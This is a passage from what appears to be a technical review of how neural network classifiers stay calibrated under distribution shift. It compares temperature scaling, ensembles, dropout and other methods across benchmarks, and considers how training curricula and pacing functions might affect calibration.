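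On ImageNet, dropout had a lower median ECE than temperature scaling (0.043 against 0.072), but a worse median Brier score (0.754 against 0.726) and a worse median NLL. Dropout apparently made the network's confidence better calibrated but its predictions less informative. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout "consistently performed better than temperature scaling" on the two image datasets, which is true of the median ECE but not of the median Brier score and NLL on ImageNet.

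In the original tables, the 25th and 75th percentile labels for CIFAR-10 NLL appear to be reversed, since the values listed for the 25th percentile are larger than those for the 75th. This does not affect the medians.

Good calibration on the ordinary test images did not reliably predict good calibration on the corrupted ones. Later work supports both this finding and the general decline in calibration as corruption increased. For example, *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that calibration error rose with corruption intensity for every method it tested on CIFAR-100.

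### Why one temperature cannot follow a shift

Developers fit the temperature $T$ once and then apply it to every later input. Mattei and Loureiro show what the fitting achieves. At the best temperature, two averages over the validation set are equal:

$$\underbrace{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_T(y_i \mid x_i)}_{\text{observed loss}} = \underbrace{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{y} p_T(y \mid x_i)\log p_T(y \mid x_i)}_{\text{expected loss}}$$

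The observed loss depends on the true labels. The expected loss is the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct, so it depends only on those probabilities. Fitting $T$ makes the two losses match on the validation data, but a shift can raise the observed loss much more than the expected loss.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes, and the winning class's logit is always 4 higher than the other's. Its confidence is then

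$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-4/T}}$$

With no correction ($T = 1$), the classifier's confidence is 98%. If it gets 90% of the validation cases right, the best temperature is 1.82, which lowers its confidence to 90%. At that temperature, observed and expected loss are both 0.33.

When the images become blurred, accuracy falls to 70%, but the logits stay as far apart as before, so confidence is still 90% and the expected loss is still 0.33. The observed loss rises to 0.76. Calibration now requires a temperature of 4.72, and finding it requires labelled blurred images, which developers usually don't have. The old temperature still helps, as it did on CIFAR-10. Without it, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 28 percentage points instead of 20.

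The frozen temperature would work if the difference between the network's logits shrank by the right amount, which in this example means from 4 to 1.54. Blur may well reduce the difference somewhat, but ordinary training does nothing in particular to make that reduction match the loss of accuracy.

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, showed that the error rate alone can make a temperature unsuitable. They used ordinary ImageNet images throughout, so the images themselves had not shifted. Their network made about 0.27 errors per correct answer on the validation set. They built validation sets of different difficulty by selecting more or fewer of the images the network got wrong, then fitted a temperature on each. Each temperature worked well on the test images when its validation set was about as difficult as the test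 set, and poorly otherwise. A shift that raises the error rate creates the same mismatch in difficulty.

Temperature scaling can work on corrupted images if it uses the right temperature for each kind of corruption. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, treated each corruption type and intensity in ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, as a separate domain. A single temperature gave good calibration on the pooled data but poor calibration on many individual domains, while a separate temperature for each domain worked. They also trained a linear model to predict the temperature from the network's internal features. On corruptions left out of its training data, this gave an average ECE of 4.6%, compared with 5.7% for a single temperature. The method needs labelled data from many domains and relies on the new shift resembling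 some of the old ones.

Several later studies also found that a single temperature does not keep a model calibrated under shift. They include *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which used satellite images with added cloud.

### Temperature scaling made the ad-click model worse

On Criteo, temperature scaling was worse than no correction. Criteo has 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, the researchers replaced categorical values with random ones and raised the probability of replacement step by step. The table shows medians over these levels of shift.

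| Criteo, median | Brier score | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.385 | 0.788 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.829 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.373 | 0.577 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.366 | 0.552 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling probably made the NLL worse because the fitted temperature was below 1. A model that gave every advert a 50% chance of a click would score 0.693, which is better than the plain model's 0.788. Raising the temperature moves every forecast towards 50%. Mattei and Loureiro prove that NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, so its curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Any temperature above 1 would therefore have improved on 0.788. A fitted temperature below 1 would mean that the model was slightly underconfident on the validation data, and that the correction made it more confident shortly before the shift made it overconfident.

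None of the methods did well on the click data. About a quarter of the examples are clicks, so always predicting a 25% chance of a click would give a Brier score of about 0.375 and an NLL of about 0.56. The ensemble barely beat that at the median level of shift, and the plain model did worse.

The ensemble also ranked differently on the two measures of calibration. Its ECE was in the middle of the methods tested, but the reliability part of its Brier score was better than the other methods' over most of the range. Dropout had the best ECE and overtook the ensemble on the Brier score once the probability of replacement passed 60%. Whether ensembles are the best-calibrated method therefore depends on the measure as well as the data.

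### Why averaging lowers confidence

Averaging reduces confidence when networks disagree. Suppose five networks classify a clear photograph of a cat, and each gives "cat" a probability of 0.95. The average is also 0.95. On a blurred photograph, three of them give "cat" 0.95 and two give "dog" 0.95. The average for "cat" is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.95 + 2 \times 0.05}{5} = 0.59$$

Each network is as confident as before, but the ensemble's confidence has fallen from 95% to 59%. Scaling a network's logits by a single temperature would still give equal confidence on the two photographs, because its logits are equally far apart on both.

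Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive the size of the effect for yes/no predictions. They define a score, the deviation from calibration (DC), as the Brier score minus the value it would have if the model's probabilities were correct:

$$\text{DC}(p) = E\left[(Y - p)^2 - p(1 - p)\right]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. DC is positive for an overconfident model, negative for an underconfident one and zero for a calibrated one. For an average $\bar{p}$ of $K$ models,

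$$\text{DC}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{DC}(p_i) - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} E\left[(p_i - p_j)^2\right]$$

The last term is never negative, so averaging always moves DC down, towards underconfidence. The more the models' predictions differ, the larger this term is and the further DC moves.

Averaging the networks' predictions improves calibration only if the individual networks are overconfident. If they are already calibrated, their average will be underconfident unless they all make identical predictions. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reaches the same conclusion and finds the effect on CIFAR-100. This effect may explain why ensembles had a higher ECE than temperature scaling on the mildest CIFAR-10 corruptions, where the individual networks were less overconfident. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts,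 the networks were already well calibrated and averaging them did not improve ECE.

Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the ensemble's predictions first and then fitting one temperature to the average. With small training sets, this could halve the ensemble's ECE on ordinary test data. The temperature would still be fixed, so it would have the same weakness under shift.

Averaging matters most on shifted inputs, but for it to help most there, the networks must also disagree more on those inputs. Zamyatin and colleagues measured disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Disagreement rose from 0.037 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 0.176 on the most corrupted ones for their ensemble, and from 0.022 to 0.088 for dropout.

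Dropout produces less disagreement because all its predictions come from variations on one trained network. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks trained from different random weights with variations sampled around a single network by dropout and three other techniques. The separately trained networks reached similar accuracy but made different mistakes. The sampled variations mostly gave the same answers as the original network, and those that differed more tended to be less accurate. The contrast was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

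### Ensembles compared with larger networks

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one of its members, so its advantage might come just from its size. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, in the plain and dropout networks. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong corruptions.

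However, the control was smaller than the ensemble. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, because most layers then have twice as many inputs and outputs. This amount of extra width didn't help, but a larger or differently designed network might still match an ensemble.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found a single large network that matched an ensemble of four smaller ones. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar photographs. They also tended to improve on a single smaller network's predictions for the same images.

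Abe and colleagues also compared ensembles with many single networks, including 137 trained on CIFAR-10. Ensembles did no better on shifted data than single networks that matched them on ordinary data, whether measured by accuracy, NLL, Brier score or a calibration error related to the Brier score. A network's ECE on ordinary data was a poor predictor of its ECE under shift, so they could not make the same comparison for ECE.

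Ovadia and colleagues compare an ensemble with the networks it contains, and Abe and colleagues confirm that the ensemble is better. But they dispute that disagreement gives an ensemble a kind of robustness that no single network could have. They also found that, on images where the individual networks were equally unsure, the networks disagreed nearly as much on ordinary data as on shifted data. The rise in disagreement under shift therefore reflects a rise in the individual networks' uncertainty. This is compatible with Rahaman and Thiery's formula, which gives the effect of disagreement, not its cause.

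A developer may still prefer an ensemble, since finding and training a single network of the same quality can be difficult. But an experiment that compares an ensemble with one network trained on a curriculum should account for the ensemble's extra computation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey that still treats ensembles as the standard to beat, recommends comparing methods with the same amount of computation for each.

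Fewer than ten networks can be enough. Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks on increasingly blurred images, and five gave most of the benefit. The benefit also varies with the type of model. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found only marginal gains for graph neural networks, including under shift.

### The ranking on MNIST did not carry over

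The MNIST results alone would have led the researchers to recommend SVI. It had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score when the digits were strongly rotated or moved. It was less confident than the other methods overall, and its high-confidence predictions were more often right.

On CIFAR-10, stochastic variational inference (SVI) had worse ECE than ensembles at both the median and the 75th percentile. The researchers could not get SVI to work well on ImageNet or with the text model. On Criteo, its median Brier score was 0.512, about what a model would get by always predicting "no click" with near certainty.

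SVI's CIFAR-10 results aren't fully comparable with those of the other methods, because SVI needed a modified network. The researchers used ranges of weights in only some layers, removed batch normalization, a standard component, and changed the activation functions. Any of these changes could have affected accuracy or confidence. The other methods ranked fairly consistently across the larger datasets, but the MNIST ranking didn't hold on them. Research on training schedules also often uses small image datasets, so its findings may not hold on larger ones either.

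### Confidence on foreign inputs

Most methods gave high-confidence answers when a digit classifier received letters. When the CIFAR-10 network received house numbers, temperature scaling spread its predictions across the classes more than any other method did, but it was not the best calibrated method on corrupted photographs. Doing well on one test evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

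With the text model, only ensembles consistently made less confident predictions on posts about unfamiliar topics than on posts about familiar ones. Temperature scaling did little to increase uncertainty on the unfamiliar posts.

The DNA test mixed sequences from the ten known classes with sequences from the 60 unknown ones. Every prediction on a sequence from an unknown class counts as wrong, so a good method should give those predictions low confidence. Ensembles did best, but even their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. That percentage depends partly on how many unknown sequences the mixture contained.

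### Synthetic shifts and an untested training order

The shifts with usable labels were all synthetic: corrupted photographs, displaced digits and randomized ad categories. This let the researchers strengthen a shift while keeping the correct answers fixed, which is hard to do with real data. Real shifts, like the sepsis model's move to a second hospital, often combine several changes. The quartiles also weight all 80 corrupted versions equally, so a camera often used in fog and rarely affected by digital noise would have a different distribution of errors.

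Ovadia and colleagues tested seven methods that change how a network represents its weights or how its outputs become probabilities. They never varied the order of the training data, so their results can't be used to estimate how a curriculum or replay would affect calibration.

These results suggest measuring two possible effects of a training schedule. A schedule could improve calibration under shift by bringing a network's logits closer together on unfamiliar inputs, which could be measured in a single network. It could also change how much separately trained networks disagree. Abe and colleagues report that their ensemble members differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training batches. Giving every member the same easy-to-hard ranking would remove some of that variation, and might make the ensemble less useful even if each network became slightly better. Ovadia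 and colleagues published their code and their models' predictions, so an experimenter could test both possibilities on the same 80 corruptions.

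## Later tests of calibration on real-world shifts

Ovadia and colleagues could measure calibration only on synthetic shifts, such as blurred photographs. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues measured it on real ones. They trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks and combined training losses that discourage overconfidence with post-hoc calibrators, which adjust a trained model's probabilities.

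| Dataset | Task | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 classes of animal | Some kinds within each class | Other kinds within each class |
| Entity30 | 30 broader classes | Some kinds within each class | Other kinds within each class |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour detection | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| CXR | Normal or diseased chest X-ray | One collection | Another collection |
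| RETINA | Severity of diabetic eye disease | One collection | Collections from two other countries |
| EMBED | Breast density in mammograms | One scanner | Five other scanners, and a second image type |
| iWildCam | 182 animal species | Some cameras | New cameras |
| DomainNet | 345 classes of object | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings and sketches |

For each task, the researchers trained six network designs from random weights and fine-tuned four or five large pre-trained models, including CLIP. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score.

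### Training losses that limit confidence

Two of the losses work in similar ways. Label smoothing changes the target. Instead of asking for a probability of 1 on the true class, it moves a small share $\lambda$ of the probability to all $C$ classes equally. Entropy regularization leaves the target alone and rewards the network for spreading its probabilities. Used together, they give

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} \left[(1-\lambda)\,y_k + \frac{\lambda}{C}\right] \log \hat{p}_k \;-\; \alpha H(\hat{p})$$

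where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Roschewitz and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ throughout. With 17 classes, the target for the true class is then about 0.95, so a network that already gets an image right no longer lowers its loss by becoming ever more confident.

Without post-hoc calibration, this combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was 50% lower than with the usual loss. Neither technique was as consistent alone. Accuracy was about the same for every loss, so the improvement came from better-calibrated confidence. The researchers chose $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ for good calibration on unshifted data, so they did not tune the loss to the shifts.

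Post-hoc calibration mostly removed the advantage. With nearly all the calibrators, the choice of loss then made no statistically significant difference. A developer who can calibrate the finished model therefore has little reason to change the loss, and might have little reason to use a curriculum either.

### Calibrators that see unrelated images

The post-hoc calibrators that did best under shift were fitted partly on images unrelated to the task. The researchers added pictures of textures to the ordinary validation data, gave each one a target with equal probability for every class, and then fitted the calibrator as usual. The same textures helped whether the task involved animals, X-rays or tissue slides.

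The idea of using unrelated images came from energy-based calibration, a recent method that needs them to set a separate temperature for each image. The method had performed very well on synthetic corruptions. When Roschewitz and colleagues used the same textures with plain temperature scaling, it did at least as well as energy-based calibration. Calibrators with the textures differed significantly from those without them, but not from one another. Density-aware calibration, also designed for shift, adjusts the temperature according to how far an image lies from the training data. It helped a lot on the mammograms, made little difference on several datasets and made some calibrators worse on Camelyon17.

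A simple calculation shows what the textures do to a single temperature. Take the two-class model from the previous section, whose logits are always 4 apart and which gets 90% of its validation cases right. Temperature scaling sets its confidence to 90%. Now add one texture for every ten validation images, and suppose the model's logits are 4 apart on those too. The best single confidence becomes the average target:

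$$\frac{10 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.5}{11} = 0.864$$

The temperature rises from 1.82 to 2.17. On blurred images, where accuracy is 70%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 16. On ordinary images, where there was no gap, the model is now underconfident by almost 4 points. The correction still applies the same temperature to blurred and clear images, so it lowers confidence on both.

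Roschewitz and colleagues found this kind of trade-off on five of the eight datasets, in which methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on in-distribution (ID) data. The proportion of textures also matters, and they chose about 10% of the validation set after comparing results on both ID and shifted data. The shifted test sets therefore had some influence on this choice. Using the same proportion for every dataset limits the advantage this gave them, but a developer facing an unknown shift could not make this comparison.

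### Pre-trained models and ensembles

Fine-tuned pre-trained models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever calibrator the researchers used. To separate this from the effect of size, they compared two networks of the same design, one trained from scratch and one pre-trained. The pre-trained one was better calibrated, whereas larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones. The textures still helped the pre-trained models. Temperature scaling with textures gave the best average of in-distribution and shifted calibration on six of the eight datasets.

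Averaging three networks also improved calibration under shift with every calibrator. Rahaman and Thiery had recommended averaging first and then fitting one temperature. In these tests, that order gave lower ECE on ID data for five datasets, but calibrating each network before averaging always gave lower ECE on shifted data. This fits Rahaman and Thiery's formula, because averaging calibrated networks produces underconfidence, which offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift causes.

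Textures often made ensembles worse on ID data and under some shifts, probably because averaging had already lowered their confidence. Ensembles of fine-tuned pre-trained models, each with its own ordinary temperature, gave the best results overall. A curriculum that improves the calibration of one small network trained from scratch might therefore not help a pre-trained model or an ensemble.

### Calibration on the WILDS datasets

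Earlier studies had measured calibration on several WILDS datasets. Yu and colleagues tested their multi-domain temperature scaling on RxRx1, where each batch of cell images is a separate domain. They fitted it on four batches and applied it to 14 new ones. For one of their three networks, average ECE on the new batches was 20.7% without calibration, 11.8% with a single temperature and 5.1% with the temperatures their method predicted. The gain was much smaller on new users' photographs of landmarks, where ECE fell from 10.8% to 9.8%.

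The method suits RxRx1 because laboratory batches resemble one another more than arbitrary shifts do. Roschewitz and colleagues consider the method's need for data from several domains highly impractical. The textures they use require no labels, but only make a model more cautious in general.

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) used six WILDS datasets to compare ordinary networks with ensembles of four or five networks and with several methods that, like stochastic variational inference (SVI), consider a range of plausible weights. The table shows their results on the shifted test data for the five classification tasks.

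| Shifted test data | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, one network | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 70.8% | 75.2% | 0.140 | 0.019 |
| FMoW, all regions | 51.8% | 56.9% | 0.353 | 0.128 |
| FMoW, worst region | 31.0% | 34.2% | 0.526 | 0.271 |
| RxRx1 | 8.3% | 12.2% | 0.262 | 0.071 |
| Amazon | 65.5% | 65.9% | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| CivilComments, all comments | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.012 | 0.010 |
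| CivilComments, worst group | 42.0% | 41.9% | 0.353 | 0.349 |

On satellite images from the worst region, the single network was right 31% of the time with an average confidence of about 84%. An ensemble halved the calibration error there and nearly eliminated it on iWildCam. A curriculum or replay schedule would need a large effect to match this, although it would need much less computation than an ensemble. The RxRx1 row is weaker evidence because the network was only 8.3% accurate, while Koh and colleagues' standard model reached 29.9%.

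Ensembles barely helped on the two text datasets. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the networks ended up too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained language model. That can't be the whole explanation, because their image networks also shared pre-trained weights and initially differed only in the final layer, yet ensembles of them worked well. Both text tasks used the same small language model, DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to it.

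Much of the calibration error was already present before the shift. On familiar data, the single networks had an ECE of 0.104 on iWildCam, 0.232 on RxRx1 and 0.049 on Amazon. On shifted data, ECE was higher by only 0.036, 0.030 and 0.018. A method that lowers ECE on shifted data may therefore only be correcting general overconfidence.

Other methods did not improve both accuracy and calibration. A form of SVI applied to the last layer raised accuracy on Amazon from 65.5% to 69.5%, but also raised ECE from 0.067 to 0.154. In the worst CivilComments group, it raised accuracy from 42.0% to 53.7% and left ECE about the same, at 0.362. Part of the accuracy gain may reflect weak baselines, since Koh and colleagues' standard models had already reached 71.9% on Amazon and 56.0% in the worst CivilComments group.

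SWAG, which collects a network's weights late in training and samples new sets of weights around them, made the model less confident in general. This cut ECE in the worst CivilComments group from 0.353 to 0.197, but raised it over all comments from 0.012 to 0.152, because the model became badly underconfident on the comments it had handled well.

Seligmann and colleagues also tried some of the methods on Camelyon17, but left it out of the main comparison. They traced much of the drop in accuracy at the new hospital to batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal features using averages from the training data. If a training schedule appears to help on Camelyon17, the improvement might come through those averages, so experimenters should repeat the test with a network that doesn't use batch normalization.

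### Newer architectures

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. As corruptions grew stronger, calibration worsened more slowly in two recent designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, than in the other families. Neither relies on convolution, in which older image networks slide small pattern detectors across the image. The difference remained after temperature scaling. This is evidence that newer networks stay calibrated under shift without special methods, which would make the effect of a training schedule matter less.

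Larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated under strong corruption. The network families that best combined accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet photographs also did so on several newly collected or unusual sets of images. Ovadia and colleagues had found good in-distribution calibration to be a poor guide to calibration under shift when they compared methods of estimating confidence, but it was a better guide in Minderer and colleagues' comparison of architectures.

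Minderer and colleagues found that the amount of pre-training data made no consistent difference to calibration on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One network had an ECE of 0.0185 after pre-training on either 1.3 million or 300 million images. This does not contradict Roschewitz and colleagues, who compared pre-training with no pre-training and measured calibration on shifted data.

Longer pre-training made networks more accurate but worse calibrated, so unequal training time could be mistaken for an effect of the schedule. In one family of networks, whether more accurate models had higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins used to compute it. With many bins, each holds few predictions, and the resulting noise inflates ECE by an amount that depends on accuracy. Two schedules that produce different accuracies could therefore appear to differ in calibration even if they are equally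 well calibrated.

De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion about newer designs in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*. Segmentation models label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. The researchers took models trained on daytime street scenes from European cities and tested them on scenes from India and on scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness. Compared with the European scenes, segmentation error in fog, rain, snow or darkness roughly doubled for recent models and tripled for older ones, while calibration error rose about 40-fold for both.

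The 40-fold figure is so high partly because the models were almost perfectly calibrated on the European scenes, but the final error was also large, at around 20 percentage points. The newer models were more accurate under shift than the older ones but no better calibrated. De Jorge and colleagues take this as a sign that findings about classification don't always apply to segmentation. The two studies also used different kinds of shift and different training data, so the task may not be the only reason their results differ.

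De Jorge and colleagues trained a small network, using only European scenes, to choose a temperature for each pixel. In bad weather, the network gave clearly lower calibration error than a single temperature fitted on the European scenes, and for some models it also beat one fitted on bad-weather images. Grouping the European scenes into clusters, each with its own temperature, did little because the new scenes did not resemble any of the clusters.

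### Good calibration from a bad rule

A model with low calibration error on one source of data may still have learned a rule that fails elsewhere. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, give the example of patients to whom a model assigns a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the model may be relying on something that differs between hospitals, such as the marks that technicians leave on X-rays. With equal numbers of these patients from each hospital, the overall rate of illness is exactly 90%, so the pooled data would not reveal the difference.

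Wald and colleagues therefore propose calibrating a model on every training domain separately. They analyze a simplified setting with two classes, normally distributed features and a linear classifier. In this setting, they prove that a model calibrated in every training domain must ignore the unreliable features if the domains vary enough and there are more than twice as many domains as unreliable features. The proof assumes unlimited data and does not cover neural networks.

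For networks, they added a penalty for calibration error in each training domain and fine-tuned the top layers. On FMoW, this raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.6% to 44.2%. On Camelyon17, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, but the original accuracies had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over only four runs, so that gain is much less certain. The researchers also changed the data splits to get validation data from several domains, so their results can't safely be compared directly with the official WILDS scores.

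Some of the improvement on Camelyon17 needed no new features, since recalibrating the finished model on pooled validation data raised its accuracy to 71.2%. Recalibration of this kind never reverses the order in which a model ranks its cases, so with two classes it can raise accuracy only by moving the cut-off between them. These results concern accuracy on new domains, not calibration.

Language models can have the same problem. After fine-tuning, they often rely on shortcuts, such as a word that happens to go with one label in the training data. Models with lower calibration error can rely on shortcuts more. Suppose that 95% of the product reviews containing the word "refund" are negative. A model that uses only this word and predicts "negative" with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated on those reviews. If a shop starts advertising free refunds and satisfied customers mention them, the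 share might fall to 60%, while the model's confidence stays at 95%. A curriculum that starts with easy examples could strengthen such a shortcut, because the reviews that fit it are likely to count as easy. ID calibration might then improve while calibration under shift gets worse.

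## Curricula and calibration in image classifiers

A curriculum can strengthen or weaken a shortcut only if it changes what a network ends up learning, and on standard image datasets it seems to change very little. Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 networks to find out when the order of examples affects accuracy. Their results suggest where to look for an effect on calibration.

### Accuracy under three orders

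Wu and colleagues ranked images by how often a network classifies them correctly without having trained on them. They also tried two other measures of difficulty: the loss of a trained network, and the point in training after which a network always classifies the image correctly. The rankings were similar, except that the ranking by one network's loss no longer matched the others after 180 passes through the data, perhaps because the network had memorized nearly every image.

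Networks tend to learn easy images first even without a curriculum. Under random sampling, networks of similar design learned the CIFAR-10 images in much the same order. An easy-first schedule left that order mostly unchanged, while a hard-first schedule made the network learn hard images sooner. This may be why easy-first training adds so little.

The main experiment combined three orders (easy-first, hard-first and random) with 180 pacing functions, which covered six shapes, five starting sizes (from 0.25% to 80% of the data) and six lengths for the phase in which the training set grows. After about 100 passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, none of the 540 combinations was significantly better than the ordinary runs that did best by chance, and the order made no visible difference. The result was the same on Food-101, a larger set of food photographs.

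When training was shortened to 50 passes, curricula still didn't help. With five passes, the easy-first order raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, and with one pass it raised accuracy more. The hard-first order didn't help in either case. With one pass, even a random order helped if the training set started small, so part of the easy-first gain came from pacing rather than the ranking.

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) offers an explanation for why the benefit fades. It analyses a one-layer network learning which half of its inputs matter. In easy examples the irrelevant inputs are zero, and in hard ones they are random noise. If the network trains on each example once, an easy-first order speeds up learning. If it trains on stored examples repeatedly until it converges, the order has no effect, because the loss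 has a single minimum and only the last set of examples determines where it is. The loss of a deep network has many minima, so the proof doesn't apply directly, but the results of Wu and colleagues follow the same pattern.

Easy-first training also helped when labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20% and 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, and the easy-first order beat the alternatives by a large margin at every level. But the best schedules at 20% and 60% noise left out the mislabelled images. These images rank among the hardest because networks trained on the other images predict their true class instead of the wrong label. Some schedules would have reached the full training set only after 1.6 times the length of training. A schedule that starts with the easiest 80% of the images and adds the rest only at that point never uses the other 20%. Discarding those images and shuffling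 the remainder would have the same effect, so this gain comes from filtering the data, not ordering it.

### Calibration and the pacing function

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2021) measured how curricula affect calibration. The effect was negligible in most runs, but curricula substantially reduced calibration error in some runs with little training time and noisy labels. Curricula and anti-curricula had almost the same effect. A poor choice of pacing function could leave a model badly miscalibrated. These findings concern training conditions, not changes in the test data.

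Short training and noisy labels are also the conditions in which Wu and colleagues found that the easy-first order improved accuracy but the hard-first order did not. If calibration responds to both orders in the same way, the cause is more likely to be the pacing function, which they share.

A pacing function changes how often the network trains on each image. The table shows this for 50,000 images and a training run as long as 100 ordinary passes. The pass counts follow from the definition of each schedule.

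| Schedule | Passes over the first-ranked image | Passes over the last-ranked image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 100 |
| 40,000 images, growing to 50,000 over the first 10% of training | 101 | 90 |
| 10,000 images, growing steadily to 50,000 over the first 80% | 181 | 20 |
| 10,000 images for the first 80%, then all 50,000 | 420 | 20 |

The numbers are the same whether the easy or the hard images come first. In the last schedule, one fifth of the images get 420 passes each, enough for a large network to memorize them. Once it has, further passes mainly raise its confidence, as Guo and colleagues observed. The other 40,000 images arrive late and get 20 passes. This is close to training on a fifth of the data, which would tend to make a network less accurate and more overconfident. The mild schedule in the second row is almost the same as ordinary training, so it should have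 little effect on calibration.

Pacing can also affect confidence when some training labels are wrong. If 20% of the labels are random, a network that learns how often labels are right, without memorizing individual images, will be about 80% confident even on clear images, so it will be underconfident on correctly labelled test images. If it trains long enough to memorize the wrong labels, it may become overconfident instead. A schedule that delays or omits the mislabelled images changes how much the network learns the error rate or memorizes the wrong labels.

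The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, complicates this explanation. Wu and colleagues lowered it to zero along a cosine curve, so 80% of the way through training it was below a tenth of its starting value. Images that enter at that point get fewer passes, and each pass also changes the network less. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that curriculum experiments rarely separate the effect of the data from the effect of the state of the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. Many optimizers use momentum, a running average of past updates, so early examples still influence the updates for a while after the data change. The paper suggests changing the curriculum while holding the optimizer's state fixed, and changing the optimizer's state while holding the curriculum fixed.

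### How calibration changes during training

If pacing matters because it changes how far a network has fitted its data, calibration should vary during training. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. ECE on the training data started low, rose to a peak and then fell. It moved together with sharpness, which measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. The table shows the correlation between ECE and sharpness during training for five optimizers.

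| Optimizer | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the full dataset | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small batches | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM, which favours weights where the loss is flat | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon, which evens out the update across directions | 0.63 | −0.10 |

With Muon, training ECE fell almost to zero while test ECE stayed high. The explanation that Morosini and colleagues offer uses the margin $m$, the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. The margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, they prove that

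$$\frac{Q}{K} \le \text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-m_i}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. If there are ten classes and every training margin is 4, training ECE lies between 0.002 and 0.165. If further training raises every margin to 8, it can't exceed 0.003. Extra passes can therefore make the network almost perfectly calibrated on the images it has memorized.

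Some test images have negative margins, and training does not raise these as it does the margins of training images. The network may instead become more confident in its wrong answers, which raises test ECE. Calibration on the training set is therefore a poor guide to whether a pacing function has helped.

Morosini and colleagues also prove a version of the upper bound for any data distribution, which would include a shifted one. It uses the smallest margin within a small distance of each input, so $Q$ can only be larger. The bound is of little use once the network makes confident mistakes. If 10% of the images have a margin of −4, $Q$ is at least 5.5, and with ten classes the upper bound on ECE is at least 49, though ECE can never exceed 1.

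Calibration depends on how far training has gone, and with some optimizers it gets worse late in training, which supports part of the pacing explanation. But Morosini and colleagues did not vary the order of the data, so they did not test whether a pacing function changes calibration in this way. An experiment could test this by using the same pacing function with easy-first, hard-first and random orders and recording test ECE throughout. The number of passes would explain the effect if the three curves coincided, but if they differed, the choice of images would matter too.

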